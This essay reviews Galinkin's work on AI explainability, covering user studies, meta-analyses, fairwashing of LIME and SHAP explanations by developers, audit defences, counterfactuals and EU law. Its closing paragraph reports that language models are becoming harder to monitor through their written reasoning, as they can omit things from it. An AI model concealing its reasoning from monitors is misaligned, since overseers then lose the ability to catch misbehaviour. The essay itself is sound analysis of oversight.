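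The same review describes a randomized study of 118 people who were not medical experts. Counterfactual explanations, which Galinkin suggests as a way forward, scored higher than LIME on questionnaires about understanding, trust and satisfaction. But people's impressions are a poor guide to whether explanations help them. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations improve people's sense that they understand a model, but have mixed effects when researchers test that understanding. In the beer-review experiment, 70% of participants found the AI useful when it came with the best-liked explanations, against 57% with only a confidence score, yet the group with explanations was not significantly more accurate.

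Professionals over-rely on AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. More experienced radiologists were affected less, but their accuracy still fell.

Explanations can sometimes help people tell correct AI recommendations from incorrect ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes one study that deliberately gave clinicians both kinds. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that explanations merely persuade, although a combined score can rise because people accept more correct recommendations, even if they don't reject more incorrect ones. The review found 11 studies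 in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the AI's reliability. Three of these still reported over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when the explanations were very reassuring or the clinicians were short of time.

### Pooled results

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give a broader but less precise picture. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed these figures, and the researchers suggested that the field focus less on them.

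That comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the experiments with explanations also differed from those without in their tasks, participants and models. Any of these differences could hide a benefit or a harm. The average could also be near zero because explanations help in some settings and hurt in others.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such a split in the same data. They separated experiments that told participants the right answer after each case from those that did not. With explanations but no such feedback, people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though this estimate rests on only 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. The proposed reason is that feedback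 can teach people when an explanation is a sign of good advice, whereas without it they can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

The beer-review experiment is a useful check on this because its participants saw the right answer after every review. As Berger and colleagues would predict, people with explanations did better than people alone or the model alone. But people who saw only a confidence score did just as well, so a good result with explanations and feedback doesn't show that the explanations contributed to it. None of the studies in the reanalysis randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

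The newest pooled estimate is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from working with AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they tested many characteristics separately without correcting for the number of tests. It also concerns a different technology from LIME and SHAP, which produce a score for each feature. A chatbot's explanation is usually a written argument that readers can check against what they know.

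## Explanations as evidence in audits and in law

Galinkin's most serious worry is that a developer who doesn't want to remove a model's bias could give reassuring explanations when a regulator asks how the model reaches its decisions. Galinkin writes that such a developer can provide explanations "with whatever properties they wish," and calls this practice fairwashing, a term from a 2019 paper by Aïvodji and colleagues.

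Researchers have shown that a developer can make a biased model yield innocuous explanations from both LIME and SHAP. This result is narrower than Galinkin's wording, which suggests that every developer can get any explanation they like. But it does mean that an honest developer and a dishonest one could present equally clean explanations, so the regulator can't use them to tell the two apart. Having the regulator run the explanation software doesn't help much, because the developer still supplied the model.

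### How much choice a developer has

A developer may not need to tamper with anything. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations, in which the giver and receiver of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, in which their interests conflict. A bank explaining a refused loan is in an adversarial situation, because the applicant may use the explanation to argue that the decision was discriminatory. The bank therefore has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

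The bank can also choose among many explanations of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four attribution methods to the same person's prediction from the same income model and got four markedly different explanations. Changing the model can have a similar effect. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. SHAP also compares each case with reference data, which someone has to select. In a toy example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to both moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

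These examples mostly concern single cases in small datasets, so they show that such disagreements happen but not how often. None of the explanations has to be false, because there is no single correct way to divide a complicated model's prediction among its features. This makes it hard for a regulator to say that the developer chose the wrong method.

Bordt and colleagues also give a reason people might trust these explanations too much. We trust a doctor's or a colleague's explanations partly because we can check them over time and stop trusting someone who keeps giving bad ones. A rejected applicant usually gets one explanation from the bank and cannot test it, so the bank risks little by giving a misleading one.

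### When both sides want the truth

The objection is much weaker when a team is debugging its own model, because the team gains nothing by fooling itself. If SHAP and LIME disagree about a feature, the engineers can investigate by retraining the model without that feature. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging and scientific discovery, and to a degree in medicine, where a company building a diagnostic tool wants the doctors who use it to succeed.

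Even a well-meaning team can choose a model for a bad reason, though. Many models perform about equally well on the same task, and Galinkin warns that developers may pick one because its explanations are pleasing.

SHAP explanations also have a technical limit, even when the people producing them act in good faith. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, described it in a 2023 blog post about a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Bordt's co-authors. Researchers have extended SHAP with terms for pairs of features, then for groups of three and so on, to record how features act in combination. The extended explanation represents the model faithfully once it includes groups as large as the largest combination the model uses. With 30 features, there can be up to 435 terms for the pairs and 4,060 more for the groups of three. A complete explanation is therefore short for simple models, which people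 could have understood anyway, but unreadable for the models that most need explaining. A short explanation can still give a debugging team a useful hint, as long as the team checks it.

### How far defences restore trust

Several researchers have tried to make explanations harder to falsify. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combined the scores from LIME and SHAP, hoping each method would make up for the other's weaknesses. They repeated an earlier deception using COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of reoffending, and got nearly the same results as the original study. The combined method resisted increasingly effective deceptions about as long as LIME did, then failed more gradually. However, the deceptive models were built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would need one built to fool the combination. They also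 haven't tested how well the combined scores explain models that weren't built to deceive.

Another approach is to score the explanations themselves. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests a measure called AXE on a recreation of the same deception. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions.) AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the manipulated ones. This is encouraging, but an auditor may have only one explanation and would need to know how low a score has to be to raise suspicion.

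When the explanation is a surrogate model, an auditor can check whether it imitates the original equally well for different groups of people. A close match for men and a poor one for women may be a sign of fairwashing, where an explanation makes an unfair model look fair. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that every surrogate is imperfect, so some difference between groups is normal, and that no known check eliminates fairwashing in general.

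There is a theoretical reason to expect this. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when the public can see all of a model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model. The review treats this as a limit on what such explanations can guarantee, but allows that they may still be useful in an audit. A check that catches some deceptions is worth running, but passing it doesn't prove that the model is fair.

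### Galinkin's alternative

In the companion paper, *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, Galinkin proposes relying less on explanations and more on routines from information security. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended, but the proof often takes more work than the program itself, so most software goes without one. Security teams instead try to reduce the number of flaws, detect the remaining ones and respond quickly when something goes wrong. Galinkin thinks AI developers should treat harm to users in the same way, and sets out a cycle of five steps:

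1. In planning and review, the team studies earlier failures before writing any code and decides what it would do if it had to withdraw the system.
2. In design review, it traces how data enter the system and what happens to the predictions. It asks, for example, whether any action follows automatically and whether the logs would let it investigate a complaint.
3. In harm modelling, people from across the organisation try to predict how the system could hurt its users or anyone else.
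4. In penetration testing, testers attack the whole system as deployed, looking for discrimination and other harms as well as security flaws.
5. In incident response, the team limits the damage from a harm that has occurred, looks for its cause and repairs it. Its findings feed into the next round of planning, which may end in a decision not to use AI at all.

Galinkin illustrates harm modelling with EMBER, a dataset for training models to recognise malicious Windows programs. One of its features is the language of the computer used to compile each program. A team might conclude from such data that Chinese is a sign of malicious software, and restrict access to Chinese-language websites. This would discriminate against Chinese speakers who wanted to visit legitimate pages. Galinkin accepts that the team might still decide the benefits outweigh the risk, but wants it to notice the risk before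 deployment.

Even an accurate explanation would not be enough in this example. SHAP might correctly show that the language feature raised a program's score, and the feature might help predict malice, but someone would still have to think of the Chinese speakers and decide whether blocking them was acceptable.

The proposal makes sense for organisations that "actually want to identify and remediate harms," as Galinkin openly assumes they do, but fairwashing is a problem because some may not. The comparison with security is weakest here, because a company that suffers a break-in is usually one of the victims and so has a reason to look for weaknesses. If its lending model discriminates, the rejected applicants bear most of the harm, and the company may profit. A dishonest company could complete all five steps on paper and keep the biased model.

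Galinkin also assumes that organisations have people with the necessary skills, though he concedes that most don't. He cites a survey in which only 3 of 28 organisations carried out security assessments of their machine learning systems. Galinkin doesn't report a trial of the cycle at any organisation, so there is no evidence yet of how many harms it would catch.

### Testing from outside

If the developer's goodwill is in doubt, someone else has to do the testing. Bordt and colleagues argue that outside testing makes the developer's explanations redundant. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an outside examiner must at least be able to submit cases and see the decisions, and an examiner with that access can look for discrimination directly.

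Suppose an examiner submits the records of 400 men and 400 women who all repaid their loans to a bank's model. If the model approves 320 of the men and 240 of the women, it rejects 20% of the men and 40% of the women. The examiner can see this difference without an explanation of the model's decisions, and the bank has no say in whose records are included.

Direct testing also has a weakness, because the examiner may not be seeing the model's usual behaviour. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that companies can alter a model's outputs to appear fair without dealing with the underlying bias, and that designing audits to withstand advanced manipulation is still an open problem. An examiner therefore has good reason to compare the test results with decisions that real customers received. The logs that Galinkin recommends for investigating complaints would help with this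 comparison if the examiner could be confident that they were complete.

Access to the source code and training data would allow more powerful tests, including retraining the model with different settings, but it still wouldn't show which of several reasonable explanations was right.

Direct testing is a better option for regulators than for individuals. A person refused a loan generally can't submit hundreds of test cases, and may have only the bank's explanation.

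### Counterfactual explanations and the refused loan

When a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of a low credit score, the applicant still doesn't know what to do about it. With a counterfactual explanation, the bank might say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €10,000 more. Galinkin prefers this kind of explanation and thinks it is promising because people want to know how to get a different outcome next time.

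Counterfactuals have another advantage over SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an applicant can't always tell from the SHAP value for income whether earning more would help. A counterfactual shows the effect of at least one specific change, and anyone with access to the model can check it by submitting the altered application.

Even so, Galinkin's review says that current ways of generating counterfactuals have "their own weaknesses and biases," and his companion paper says they have not developed far enough for use. Neither paper goes into detail, but Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. The bank might truthfully tell our applicant to earn more, borrow less or stay longer in the same job, while leaving out the one counterfactual that would reveal a problem, such as approval at a different postcode.

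The advice can also go out of date. Using the same data, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant with one kind of model. Fewer than half of these counterfactuals also worked on a second kind of model that had made the same decision. An applicant who spends a year following the bank's advice could be turned down again if the bank replaces its model in the meantime.

### What European law requires

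Galinkin writes that "nearly all legislation proposed to date" requires interpretability. He cites no survey of legislation, and the main bill he refers to, the European Union's draft AI Act, is weak support for the claim. Bordt and colleagues analysed that draft and found no general duty to explain. It required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, which arguably fell short of requiring explanations in the computer science sense. For certain other systems, the main duty was to disclose that AI was involved. Galinkin words the claim more carefully in his companion paper, where he writes that regulations "encourage or require" such methods.

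The EU already had a relevant law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. A recital, part of the introductory text and not binding in the same way as the articles, also mentions a right to an explanation. Lawyers disagreed for years about what rights this gave people, and Bordt and colleagues predicted that the EU's Court of Justice would have to settle it.

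In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the GDPR gives people in this position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The person must be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

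The ruling does not require SHAP or any other method. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which SHAP values are poorly suited to provide. An explanation that looks reasonable but misrepresents the model would not meet the ruling's "actually applied" standard. The trade-secret procedure gives an independent body a chance to look further, but that body would need the expertise to spot a misleading explanation.

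The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, went further than the draft that Galinkin and Bordt read. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

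Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to interpret and override its output, be able to stop the system, and be aware of the danger of over-reliance. It mentions interpretation tools as an example of what could help them, but names no particular tool. Neither Article 14 nor Article 86 requires SHAP, and a company can't assume that a SHAP chart satisfies either one.

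Most of these duties are not yet in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for many stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The human oversight rules for a lending model therefore start on the later date.

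It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a separate chapter from the postponed duties, and the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so a company might argue that nobody can use it until the rules for those systems apply. In the meantime, a person refused credit by a fully automated system can rely on the GDPR and the 2025 ruling.

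### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning as they work, and developers treat it as a kind of explanation and monitor it for misbehaviour. Galinkin's 2022 review does not address this, and none of the three posts on his NVIDIA author page is about explainability. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this evidence is getting weaker. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, and are better at leaving things out of what they do write when told to.
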